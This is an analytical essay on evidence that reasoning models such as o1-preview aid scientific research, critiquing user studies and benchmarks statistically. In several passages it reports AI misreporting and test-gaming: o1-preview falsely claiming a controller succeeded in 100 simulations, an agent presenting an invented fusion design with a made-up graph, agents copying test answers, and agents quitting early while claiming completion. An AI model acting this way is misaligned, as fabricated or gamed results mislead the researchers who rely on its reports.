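The researchers rated o1-preview from 1 to 5 on whether it helped with novel advances, whether it improved productivity, how good its solution was, how strong it was as a colleague (from "high school or lower" to "post-doc"), and how important access to it was for their team.

They rated the solution acceptable or better in 80% of the projects (about 13 of the 16) and strong or better in 40% (about 6). They generally found the ideas modestly novel. Most compared the model to a master's or PhD student, and one compared it to a post-doc. All but one called access to it important or essential.

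None of the five questions had the researchers compare o1-preview with GPT-4o. A researcher who gave o1-preview's solution 4 out of 5 might also have given GPT-4o's a 4. The question about access is even less informative, because the researchers had to take into account "the improvements expected over the next few years". A high rating could reflect only their hopes for later models.

Many of the researchers thought they had worked at least twice as fast. One spent two days computing the shortest paths between colours in a geometry that Erwin Schrödinger proposed in 1920, and estimated that this would have taken two weeks without AI. Another did about a day's algebra for a quantum algorithm in an hour, including the time to check it. But both estimates compare o1-preview with no AI, so they can't show that it saved more time than GPT-4o would have. They are also guesses, and randomised trials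 have since found that people can badly misjudge how much time an AI tool saves them.

Not everyone saved time. In a combustion project, o1-preview often slowed the work with incomplete or overly broad answers. In an alloy-design project, the model wrote useful simulation scripts, but checking and debugging them took up some of the time saved.

### The projects that included an earlier model

Seven of the 16 projects compared o1-preview with an earlier model.

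| Project | Earlier model | How o1-preview compared |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-security puzzles | GPT-4o | Better |
| Averages over random vectors | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Better |
| Placing sensors in a power grid | GPT-4 models | Better, especially in problem-solving and coding |
| Protein design | GPT-4o | Better, judged partly by the number of items listed |
| Fusion target design | GPT-4o | No substantial advantage |
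| Control theory | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All failed |
| Forecasting from sparse data | Its predecessor | Slower and more verbose |

The puzzles provide the fairest comparison. They came from Cyber Fire, a security training programme run by the US Department of Energy's laboratories, and ranged from simple sequences to encrypted and compressed data. The researchers tested the models on 23 questions, starting a new conversation for each so that a model couldn't reuse information from earlier ones. They found o1-preview significantly more capable but called the questions "toy problems".

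The problem about random vectors came from a proof in a research paper, for which the researcher needed the average value of an expression involving random unit vectors at right angles to each other in n dimensions. Symmetry often helps with such problems. For example, the squares of a unit vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square must average 1/n. o1-preview used arguments of this kind and solved the problem on its first attempt. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed some intermediate steps after several hints but never finished.

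Pruet and colleagues caution that the human help in this project was not uniform or consistent. On this problem, though, the older models failed even with the hints, so unequal help can't explain o1-preview's success. The result is good evidence about this problem but only weakly supports claims about derivations in general.

The goal of the protein project was a protein that changes its function in response to conditions such as light or acidity. o1-preview listed nine categories of protein parts that could sense such changes, and GPT-4o listed four. When the researcher asked for examples, o1-preview produced a table with 50 rows and GPT-4o one with 20.

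Counting items is a poor way to compare the models because it ignores whether the items are correct, distinct and useful. If each table had 15 usable rows, the longer one would be worse, since a biologist would have to rule out 35 bad rows instead of 5. The count also depends on the request, because a user who wants 50 rows from GPT-4o can ask for them. Length can also sway the person judging. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researcher also found o1-preview's suggestions for testing and stability more detailed. That is more relevant than the number of rows, but nobody else graded the suggestions.

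The forecasting project involved predicting turbulence from a few sensors. o1-preview gave a coherent research plan but kept returning to one simulation method, even though that method repeatedly produced numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent. The model's code was hard to debug, and the researcher did not find o1-preview clearly better than other models.

### Similar fusion designs, better explanations

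In inertial confinement fusion, a laser or other driver compresses a small capsule of fuel until the atoms fuse. The researcher asked o1-preview and GPT-4o to choose the materials and thicknesses of the capsule's layers and the shape of the laser pulse. The researcher ran each design in a simulator called Helios, told the model how many neutrons the design had produced, and asked for a better one. With about ten simulations per case, both models reached designs that produced near or above 10¹⁶ neutrons. The prompts had asked for more than 10¹⁷. The researcher did not think o1-preview's designs were substantially better than GPT-4o's.

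Two differences in the test conditions probably favoured GPT-4o. It received a paper about this type of capsule as a PDF. Because o1-preview couldn't accept the file, the researcher tried it once without the paper and once with the text pasted in. The researcher also suggested to GPT-4o at one point that its laser pulses were too long. This small trial may therefore have missed an advantage of o1-preview.

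The researcher was still "very impressed" with o1-preview, mainly because its reasoning sounded like a professional designer's. This is the study's clearest case of a model making a good impression without producing a better result. Without GPT-4o's designs for comparison, a reader would have had little except the researcher's impression by which to judge o1-preview.

Some of the same Los Alamos researchers later connected the full o1 directly to Helios. *URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) reports that their agent found designs above 10¹⁷ neutrons in fewer than ten simulations. Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search method, needed at least 47 to do as well. So o1 could be very useful for this task with the right scaffold. But the researchers didn't run the same agent with a chat model, so the result doesn't show how much o1's reasoning contributed.

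### Errors that sound right

The control-theory researcher chose a problem from their own PhD work, which nobody had solved until 2012. The task is to stabilise a system when the effect of the controls varies unpredictably and can reverse, like driving a car whose steering sometimes works backwards. o1-preview proposed a technique called a Nussbaum gain, which is designed for systems where the direction of the controls is unknown but works only if that direction never changes. In a step labelled "Key insight", the proof wrongly claimed that the stabilising effects would dominate over time. In simulation, the system swung further and further from its target.

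The researcher then asked GPT-4o and o1-preview to propose ten controllers each and simulate them from 100 starting points. Both models reported that all ten had failed. The researcher told o1-preview to try other techniques, and it reported that one had worked in all 100 runs. When the researcher ran its code, the system diverged, so that code can't have produced the 100 successes. o1-preview attributed the problem to numerical errors and rewrote the program, which failed in the same way. For anyone relying on the answer, GPT-4o's report of failure was more useful than o1-preview's false report of success.

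The later Los Alamos agent made a similar error. Once, when its connection to Helios was broken, it wrote that it couldn't run the simulator, then presented an invented design with a plausible graph of the design's improvement.

The errors in the fusion explanations were easier to miss. Designers try to limit preheat, the heating of the fuel before compression, because hot fuel is harder to compress. o1-preview recommended adding a heavy element to the capsule's outer layer, arguing that the extra X-rays would reduce preheat, when they would actually increase it. GPT-4o wrongly claimed that gold would improve compression by increasing preheat. The researcher, who had a decent but rusty background in the field, thought a physicist would spot such errors immediately but someone with less expertise could overlook them. The researcher wasn't sure whether another of GPT-4o's claims, about laser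 pulses and instabilities, was true.

If a new model's explanations improve more than its physics, non-specialist graders will overestimate its progress.

Experiments with non-specialists support this concern. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a model's response to help them. When the response was correct and had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. In both cases, people followed the model more often when its response included an explanation.

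*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how seeing a reasoning model's chain of thought affects people's trust in its answers. High-school graduates were given answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, half of them wrong. With the chain of thought, people accepted 75% of the correct answers, compared with 60% without it, but they still accepted 54% of the wrong ones. There is no sign that reading the reasoning helped people catch errors, though with only 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on how often they accepted wrong answers.

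Specialists still find such errors in newer models' work. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert mathematicians refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems. Many of the proofs covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. The control-theory researcher had described the same fault in o1-preview. A grader who can follow only the routine steps may find nothing wrong with such a proof.

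Los Alamos has since built a much stricter test of fusion knowledge. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) had models answer 250 questions three times each. Two fusion researchers vetted every question, and three AI judges graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The judges found critical errors in 58–71% of the numerical answers, depending on the model. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, which were not the strongest available at the time.

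In one of the problems, a light fluid pushes against a heavy one and a small ripple grows on the boundary between them. A simple formula describes the early growth. By 3.3 nanoseconds, it gives an amplitude of 100 micrometres, as large as the ripple's wavelength, but the formula stops being valid long before that. GPT-5.4 used a version of it. Claude Sonnet 5's answer included a warning that the formula no longer applied but didn't give the correct value.

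AI graders can miss these errors too. One judge gave full marks to an attempt at this problem, although the other two found a critical error in it. Radha and colleagues used the median of the three scores, so the mistake didn't affect the result.

### What would have made it a test

Pruet and colleagues write that they did not intend a "rigorous or statistically defensible" study. They wanted a quick first impression, and the study is useful for that. It gives good reason to think that o1-preview could help with many kinds of research under expert supervision. The evidence that it helped more than GPT-4o is much weaker. Nine projects made no comparison with an earlier model, and the other seven used different models and different amounts of help. In general, the person who chose the problem also wrote the prompts, knew which model was answering and graded the result.

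The same people could have run a real test in not much more time by making a few changes:

- Give every problem to GPT-4o as well, with the same opening prompt, the same documents pasted in as text and the same limit on hints.
- Decide in advance what counts as a solution. The control-theory researcher did this for the simulations by requiring the system to stay within 0.001 of zero after two seconds.
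- Remove the models' names and have another specialist in the field grade both answers.
- Count the problems on which each model's answer was better.

With 16 problems and no ties, o1-preview would have had to win at least 13 to pass a sign test at the usual threshold. If its true win rate were 80%, it would have won that many in about 60% of such studies. The test could therefore have detected a large advantage but might well have missed a moderate one. Graders might also have recognised o1-preview by its style, so asking them to mark particular steps would have been better than asking for an overall impression.

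Measuring speed would have been harder, because a researcher who has solved a problem with one model can't start the same problem afresh with the other. The organisers would have had to assign models to researchers at random and record the hours they worked.

First Proof, the project behind Abouzaid and colleagues' test, shows that researchers' own problems can be used to compare AI systems much more carefully. The organisers ran the systems themselves, replaced the systems' names with those of animals and sent each solution to two or three expert referees. In its third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system would score higher by giving no answer. Under such a rule, o1-preview would have lost marks for its 100 false successes.

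## Programming tasks taken from published research

At Los Alamos and Michigan, the researcher who chose a problem usually also judged the model's answer. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separated these roles. It took 102 programming tasks from 44 peer-reviewed papers, set the criteria for success in advance and tested six models on every task, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and the chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

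### Tasks, measures and set-ups

The papers come from bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographic information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. For each task, the model receives an instruction and a preview of the data, and must write a single Python program that produces the result. One task is to predict which drugs are toxic. Another is to work out from motion-sensor data when a person fell asleep and woke up. Nine specialists checked that the tasks were realistic and supplied optional hints, such as a formula or an example of how to use a software library.

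The tasks require data analysis, but the question is already chosen. Chen and colleagues also left out programs that take more than ten minutes to run, so the benchmark has few tasks with large datasets or complex methods. In early trials, some agents copied the answers from the test data instead of training a model, so the researchers replaced those answers with dummy values.

Chen and colleagues' main measure is the success rate, the share of tasks on which the program's output meets the task's criterion. The drug-toxicity program, for example, must predict about as well as the published one. When the output is a figure, GPT-4o compares it with the correct figure. They also recorded how often a program ran without errors and saved its output in the right place, and how closely its code resembled the reference program.

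Code similarity was a poor guide to success. In one set-up, o1-preview solved three times as many tasks as GPT-4o, but their similarity scores were close, at 84.5 and 81.7. The difference arose because every successful program automatically gets 100. On the tasks they failed, both models averaged about 80.

The researchers used three set-ups. In direct prompting, the model writes the program once, with no feedback from running it. In self-debugging, a simple scaffold runs the program and returns the result or error message to the model, which can then revise the code. The third, OpenHands CodeAct, is a general-purpose agent framework that gives the model Python, a command line and a web browser. o1-preview did not yet work with OpenHands, so the researchers tested it only with direct prompting and self-debugging.

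### What running the code adds

The table gives the mean success rate over three runs, in percent.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.5 | 11.8 | 23.9 |
| OpenHands | 13.1 | 14.1 | – |
| Self-debugging | 14.7 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Direct prompting, with hints | 8.2 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| OpenHands, with hints | 16.7 | 15.7 | – |
| Self-debugging, with hints | 15.0 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

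When the models had to write code without running it, o1-preview solved twice as many tasks as Claude and three times as many as GPT-4o. Self-debugging roughly doubled Claude's and GPT-4o's scores but added only 3.2 points to o1-preview's. Without hints, self-debugging reduced o1-preview's lead over Claude from 12.1 points to 4.2. With hints, the lead disappeared, although o1-preview cost $0.853 per task and Claude $0.072.

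Feedback from running the code can replace much of what built-in reasoning adds. Claude with self-debugging solved 22.9% of the tasks at $0.066 per task, while o1-preview without self-debugging solved 23.9% at $0.237 per task.

The likely reason is that most of the failed programs had the right overall structure but contained small errors, such as a missing step or a wrong call to a library. A reasoning model can find some of these by checking its work before it answers, but running the program exposes any error that makes it crash. Under direct prompting, 36% of Claude's programs and 56% of o1-preview's ran properly. With self-debugging, 84% of Claude's and 85% of o1-preview's did. A program that runs but gives the wrong answer produces no error message, and o1-preview may have kept a small advantage in avoiding such mistakes. Of the programs that ran, 32% of o1-preview's were correct, compared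 with 27% of Claude's.

GPT-4o caught up much less. Even with self-debugging, it solved only 14.7% of the tasks, about half of o1-preview's score. So a scientist who switched from GPT-4o to o1-preview in autumn 2024 could expect better code with or without self-debugging. A scientist who already used Claude with a tool that ran its code had little to gain from switching.

With direct prompting, the hints lowered o1-preview's score from 23.9% to 18.3%. Chen and colleagues noticed that hints often led models to try specialised libraries and use them incorrectly, and o1-preview's programs crashed more often with hints. The researchers also warned that comparing o1-preview with the other models might be unfair, since it used extra computation for reasoning and ran with different settings.

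### Why best of three is a different measure

The paper's abstract gives higher scores, 42.2% for o1-preview and 32.4% for the best chat model without hints. For these scores, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

The difference between a mean and a best-of-three score depends on how consistent the model is. A model that solves the same 28% of tasks every time scores 28% on both. A model with a 28% chance of solving each task on any attempt has the same mean, but its best-of-three score is 1 − 0.72³, or 63%.

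With self-debugging and hints, o1-preview and Claude each succeeded in 85 of 306 attempts, so their mean success rates are equal. But o1-preview's successes covered 42 different tasks and Claude's covered 35, which gives best-of-three scores of 41.2% and 34.3%. The headline table therefore shows o1-preview about seven points ahead, even though a single attempt by either model was equally likely to succeed.

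Best of three is a reasonable measure if the scientist can easily tell which program is right, but the mean is closer to what the scientist will get when the analysis has no known answer.

### Why repeated runs understate the uncertainty

Across the three self-debugging runs without hints, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for o1-preview and 2.0 for Claude. These figures measure only how much a score varies when the same model repeats the same 102 tasks. Scores could also vary with a different set of 102 tasks, so o1-preview's 4.2-point lead may be less secure than these deviations suggest.

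As an extreme example, Llama 3.1 405B with direct prompting and hints scored 2.9% (three of 102 tasks) in all three runs, so its standard deviation was zero. On another set of tasks, it could easily have solved one or six.

The formula used for the GPQA standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n), accounts for the choice of tasks. It gives standard errors of 4.4 points for o1-preview, 4.2 for Claude and 6.1 for the difference between them. The 95% interval for o1-preview's 4.2-point lead runs from about −8 to +16 points. As with GPQA, this interval is probably too wide, but the lead could still easily be due to chance. Under direct prompting, o1-preview leads Claude by 2.3 standard errors and GPT-4o by 3.3, so those leads are probably real.

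The interval could also be too narrow, because the 102 tasks come from only 44 papers. Tasks from the same paper may share data and software, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the next. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, handles this problem well. Many of its tasks are variants of the same scenario, so it draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time to see how much it varies. With 146 scenarios, the uncertainty is about ±8 points. It also compares models task by task, which allows it to detect leads of 7.7 to 10 points. ScienceAgentBench could use the same method by resampling papers.

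### MLE-bench: two models in the same scaffold

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared o1-preview and GPT-4o on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. It wins a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entries (the top 10% in the largest competitions).

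All three models used AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle that repeatedly prompts the model to improve its solution. o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, GPT-4o in 8.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6%. o1-preview did best even though all three could run their code, so feedback from running code does not always remove its advantage.

Much of that advantage came from handing in a usable file. o1-preview made a valid submission in 83% of attempts and GPT-4o in 55%. Among valid submissions, about 20% of o1-preview's won medals and 16% of GPT-4o's. (GPT-4o may have failed to submit mostly in the harder competitions, in which case the comparison flatters it.)

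The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o scored 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. In OpenHands and MLAB, which are general-purpose scaffolds, agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. o1-preview's score also depended on the scaffold. On OpenAI's official *MLE-bench* leaderboard, it scored 17.1% with AIDE and 22.4% with R&D-Agent, a later scaffold.

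GPT-4o could match o1-preview by making more attempts. When its best of six attempts was counted, it won a medal in 17.0% of competitions, but six attempts can take six days. Chan and colleagues don't report how many tokens GPT-4o used, so we can't tell which option was cheaper.

Calculating the standard error from repeated runs again makes the result look more certain than it is. o1-preview's 8.2-point lead is almost seven times that standard error, but only about 1.5 times the one from the formula for 75 tasks. The right standard error is probably between the two, because Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times on the same competitions.

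They also tested whether GPT-4o was relying on memory by rewriting the descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. Its score barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They didn't repeat this test with o1-preview.

### PaperBench: a new scaffold reverses the order

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. They worked with the papers' authors to divide each reproduction into specific requirements, 8,316 in all. An AI judge marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is a weighted average, so partial work earns credit.

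The first scaffold, BasicAgent, let the model decide when it had finished. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, either claiming to be done or reporting a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and prompts the model to work in small steps. The scores, in percent, are for 12-hour runs:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
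|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 4.1 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| IterativeAgent | not tested | 16.1 | 24.4 |

Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent, and o1 led by 8.3 with IterativeAgent. Neither result shows which model is better at reproducing research in general. IterativeAgent changed the prompts and also prevented models from stopping early, and the new prompts seem to have suited OpenAI's reasoning models. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude might have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept the original prompts and only prevented it from stopping early. o1's lead over GPT-4o with BasicAgent is also hard to interpret, since both models often gave up early.

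The published standard errors are 0.8 points or less, but they again come from repeated runs. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is few, and point out that the benchmark tests thousands of requirements. However, the requirements within a paper are not independent. If an agent fails to write the script that runs its code, it loses every mark for execution and results. If a model's score varied between papers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 15/√20, or 3.4 points, however many requirements each paper had.

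Better statistics would be expensive. A single 12-hour attempt by o1 at one paper cost about $400, plus $66 for grading.

Other agent tests from the period also show no general advantage for reasoning models. The website *Reasoning Model Evaluations* lists results from CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun a paper's existing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.8% and o1-mini 24.4%, though o1-mini was OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. According to the site, researchers tend to test reasoning models where they expect gains and may not report failures.

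### Where the scores stand in 2026

ScienceAgentBench contains some faulty tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an automated audit, found one in which models were told to give drugs in a chemical notation but the grading program checked for their names. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected 12 of the benchmark's tasks, which changed the scores of the models tested by at most about two points. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has since run newer models on the original benchmark.

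Moussa and colleagues also built 565 new tasks of the same kind. GPT-5.4 solved 39% of a sample of 75, but this is probably an underestimate, because their automatic graders accepted only 66% of the correct solutions when compared with human-written graders on other tasks. Newer models do well on a different set of scientific programming tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), which involve repairing or extending large programs. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% of 85 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 64.6% and GPT-6 Astra 63.1%. The developers caution against treating this as a firm ranking. Their error bars, like those of 2024, reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks.

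The best score on MLE-bench's official leaderboard was 77.8% as of February 2026, but that agent used test answers that some competitions accidentally reveal. The best score not flagged for this was 61.3%. In August, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Praxist* that Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code won medals in 73.3% of competitions. Their scaffold, running a DeepSeek model, won medals in 80.0% at about a twelfth of the cost. But they counted the highest-scoring eligible attempt at each competition, so the 80.0% is closer to a best-of-many score than to pass@1.

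*PaperBenchX* (2026), a successor to PaperBench, has 93 reproduction tasks from several disciplines. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.2%. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, so even a larger gap would not have shown which was better. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6 Astra passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks.

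## The same model with reasoning switched on and off

o1 and GPT-4o are different models, so no comparison between them can show that reasoning causes o1's lead. OpenAI gave o1 extra reinforcement learning, may have trained it on different data, and has not published the size of either network. If o1 writes better analysis code than GPT-4o, any of these differences could be the reason.

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, because the trained network stays the same. Any difference in scores then comes from what the model does while it answers, or from chance.

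Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off measures only part of the effect of reasoning training, because the training changes the network and those changes remain when a user turns reasoning off. A model could gain a lot from reasoning training and still show a small on/off difference.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested agents built on nine models on nine benchmarks covering research, programming, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They compared three Claude models with reasoning off and on, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort, keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. In 21 of the 36 comparisons, accuracy was the same or lower with more reasoning.

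Three of the benchmarks involve research: ScienceAgentBench, CORE-Bench (rerunning a paper's code) and SciCode (writing programs for problems in the natural sciences and mathematics). The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent solved, first with less reasoning and then with more.

| | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | Claude Opus 4.1, off → on | o4-mini, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
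| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 22.6 → 30.4 | 27.4 → 26.5 | 27.4 → 27.4 |
| CORE-Bench, specialised scaffold | 45 | 35.6 → 24.4 | 51.1 → 42.2 | 17.8 → 26.7 |
| CORE-Bench, general-purpose scaffold | 45 | 31.1 → 37.8 | 35.6 → 33.3 | 15.6 → 35.6 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3.1 → 4.6 | 7.7 → 6.9 | 4.6 → 4.6 |

More reasoning raised the score in five comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved eight more tasks with reasoning on, while Opus 4.1 solved one fewer.

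A net gain of eight tasks is weaker evidence that reasoning helps if the model also failed some tasks that it solved without reasoning. If it gained eight tasks and lost none, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.008. If it gained 15 and lost seven, the p-value is 0.13. Kapoor and colleagues have released the agents' logs, so anyone can count the gains and losses. They ran most evaluations only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much an agent's score varies between runs.

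The CORE-Bench results suggest that the effect of reasoning can vary a lot with the scaffold. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five fewer papers in the specialised scaffold and three more in the other. The specialised scaffold may work badly with reasoning, but with 45 papers and one run, chance is at least as good an explanation.

### What the count of 21 in 36 leaves out

In Kapoor and colleagues' results, more reasoning reduced accuracy in 17 of 36 comparisons, raised it in 15 and left it unchanged in four. They write in their abstract that it reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but that is true only if the four ties are counted as losses, for a total of 21. A sign test on the 15 gains and 17 losses gives a p-value of 0.86, so the counts provide no evidence that more reasoning reduces accuracy.

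It is weak evidence against a benefit too. If more reasoning helped in 60% of such comparisons, a count this low would still occur about one time in ten. That calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, which they are not, because the same models appear repeatedly and three of them attempt the same 45 papers with two scaffolds each. If one scaffold handles Claude's reasoning badly, for example, it can produce several losses at once.

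Counting gains and losses also ignores their size. On programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, o4-mini solved 30.9% at low effort and 58.0% at high effort, a difference of about 83 problems out of 307. On a web-browsing benchmark, the same change in effort raised its score from 31.7% to 32.0%, or one more task out of 300. In the largest loss, Opus 4.1 solved 11 fewer of 50 customer-service tasks with reasoning on. Across all 36 comparisons, scores rose by an average of about 0.4 points.

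That average combines two different results. In the 24 Claude comparisons, the only ones with reasoning fully off on one side, the average score fell by 1.4 points. In the other 12, which compare two settings of o4-mini that both use reasoning, it rose by 4.1 points.

The reasoning budgets may explain part of this. For Claude, "high" meant 4,096 tokens, the default in the software that connected the agents to the models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its settings allow. The Claude results therefore show that a fairly small reasoning budget brought no general improvement to these agents, though a large one might have done more.

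In half of the 24 Claude comparisons, the agent cost less to run with reasoning on. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $415 with reasoning off and $114 with it on, with nearly the same accuracy (37.0% off, 35.8% on). An agent that reasons before it acts may need fewer steps. The two runs in an on/off comparison can therefore differ in the number of searches and tool calls as well as in the length of the reasoning. A user might care more about the saving than about one point of accuracy.

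The agents also had tools. In the 2024 tests on ScienceAgentBench, running the code and reading the error messages gave chat models much of the benefit that o1-preview got from reasoning. Tools may also have made up for the lack of reasoning here. If so, we can learn little from the results about how much reasoning helps on problems that a model has to solve without outside feedback.

### IsoSci: the same steps with different facts

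In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) asked a narrower question: when reasoning helps a model with a science problem, does it help the model follow the steps or recall the facts? They built 144 pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair come from different sciences and require the same sequence of steps but different knowledge. Most of the original problems came from existing tests, including GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their counterparts, and three language models checked them.

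In one pair, the physics problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas that fills 49.2 litres at 300 K. The model has to recall the formula PV = nRT, put in the values and calculate:

P = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 = 1.0 atmosphere

The chemistry problem asks for the pH of a weak acid with a concentration C of 0.10 M and a dissociation constant Kₐ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The steps are the same, with a different formula:

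pH = −log √(Kₐ × C) = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁶) = 2.87

Suppose a model gets both problems wrong with reasoning off. If it gets both right with reasoning on, Abdaljalil and colleagues credit the improvement to the steps, since the two problems share them. If it gets only one right, they credit the improvement to knowledge.

Only two of the five model pairs tested were the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Each of the other three included a reasoning model and a different chat model.

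| Comparison | Type | Pairs with a gain on one problem | Pairs with a gain on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | On/off | 17 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | On/off | 8 | 0 |
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | Different models | 16 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | Different models | 8 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | Different models | 14 | 4 |
| Total | | 63 | 6 |

In 63 of the 69 pairs that showed any gain, the gain was on only one problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short science problems, reasoning works mainly as a longer search of the model's memory. Their 8,408 evaluations come from the first three comparisons in the table, which they also ran on three other science tests.

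The conclusion doesn't follow from the count. The acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division. A model that knows both formulas but slips on the logarithm would gain only on the acid problem, and the method would attribute that gain to knowledge even though the model had improved its arithmetic. The method also can't record a gain on both problems if the model already got one of them right with reasoning off. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that uneven gains of this kind inflate the share they attribute to knowledge.

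### Could chance produce the same pattern?

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems that it had failed with reasoning off, and failed 20 that it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. The figure of 63 of 69 counts only the gains. When gains and losses are this close, most of them may be borderline answers that could have gone either way.

If Qwen3-32B's 21 gains were scattered at random over the 288 problems, few pairs would have a gain on both problems. There are 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 ways to choose two of the gains, and any two would have a 1 in 287 chance of being on paired problems. We would therefore expect 210/287, or about 0.7, pairs with a gain on both problems, and Qwen3-32B had two. For all five comparisons together, the same calculation predicts about two such pairs, in which case 97% of the gains would be on only one problem of a pair. The actual share was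 91%.

So noise alone would produce an even stronger version of the pattern that Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute to knowledge. Six pairs showed gains on both problems, slightly more than chance predicts. This is weak evidence that the steps improved somewhat, although difficult problems may have tended to be paired with each other. A better control would be to run each model twice with reasoning off and count the second run's "gains" over the first.

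Gemini 2.0 Flash may have provided such a control by accident. Google introduced its reasoning switch with the later Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it isn't clear that the setting did anything on the older model. Its scores with the setting on and off were within 1.5 points of each other on all four tests. All eight of the gains fell on one problem of a pair, and if the setting did nothing, they were all noise.

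Another problem with the "off" condition is that the prompt told every model to think step by step and show its reasoning. The experiment therefore compared an ordinary chain of thought with a chain of thought plus a separate reasoning phase. That comparison is useful for someone deciding whether to pay for the extra phase, but it can't measure the total contribution of reasoning.

Abdaljalil and colleagues also excluded 23% of the responses in their main tests, mostly because the model ran out of tokens before it finished. On IsoSci, about 30% of Qwen3-32B's responses were unusable in each mode. With reasoning on, it scored only 29.8% on GPQA Diamond. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of the size, and it scored 59.1% on GPQA with reasoning on and 47.9% with it off. A larger model from the same family shouldn't do half as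 well, so the IsoSci set-up probably greatly understated what Qwen3-32B could do.

The results for o3-mini are similarly puzzling. It beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond but lost to it by 24.7 points on the easier IsoSci problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of benchmark determines which kind of model looks better. The scoring method may explain part of the reversal. Their program looked first for "Final Answer" in bold and used cruder rules if it didn't find it, so a model with a different writing style could lose marks for correct answers.

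### Giving the model the facts

A more direct way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to supply the knowledge. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained versions of each on DeepSeek R1's worked solutions, including its full chains of thought. They also had R1 attempt the test questions, extracted general facts from its reasoning, and put these facts in the prompt. As a control, they gave each model facts extracted from its own reasoning instead.

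The table gives accuracy on GPQA in percent. The reasoning-trained versions learned from both mathematics and science problems.

| | With its own facts | With R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-trained | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 39.4 | 54.7 |

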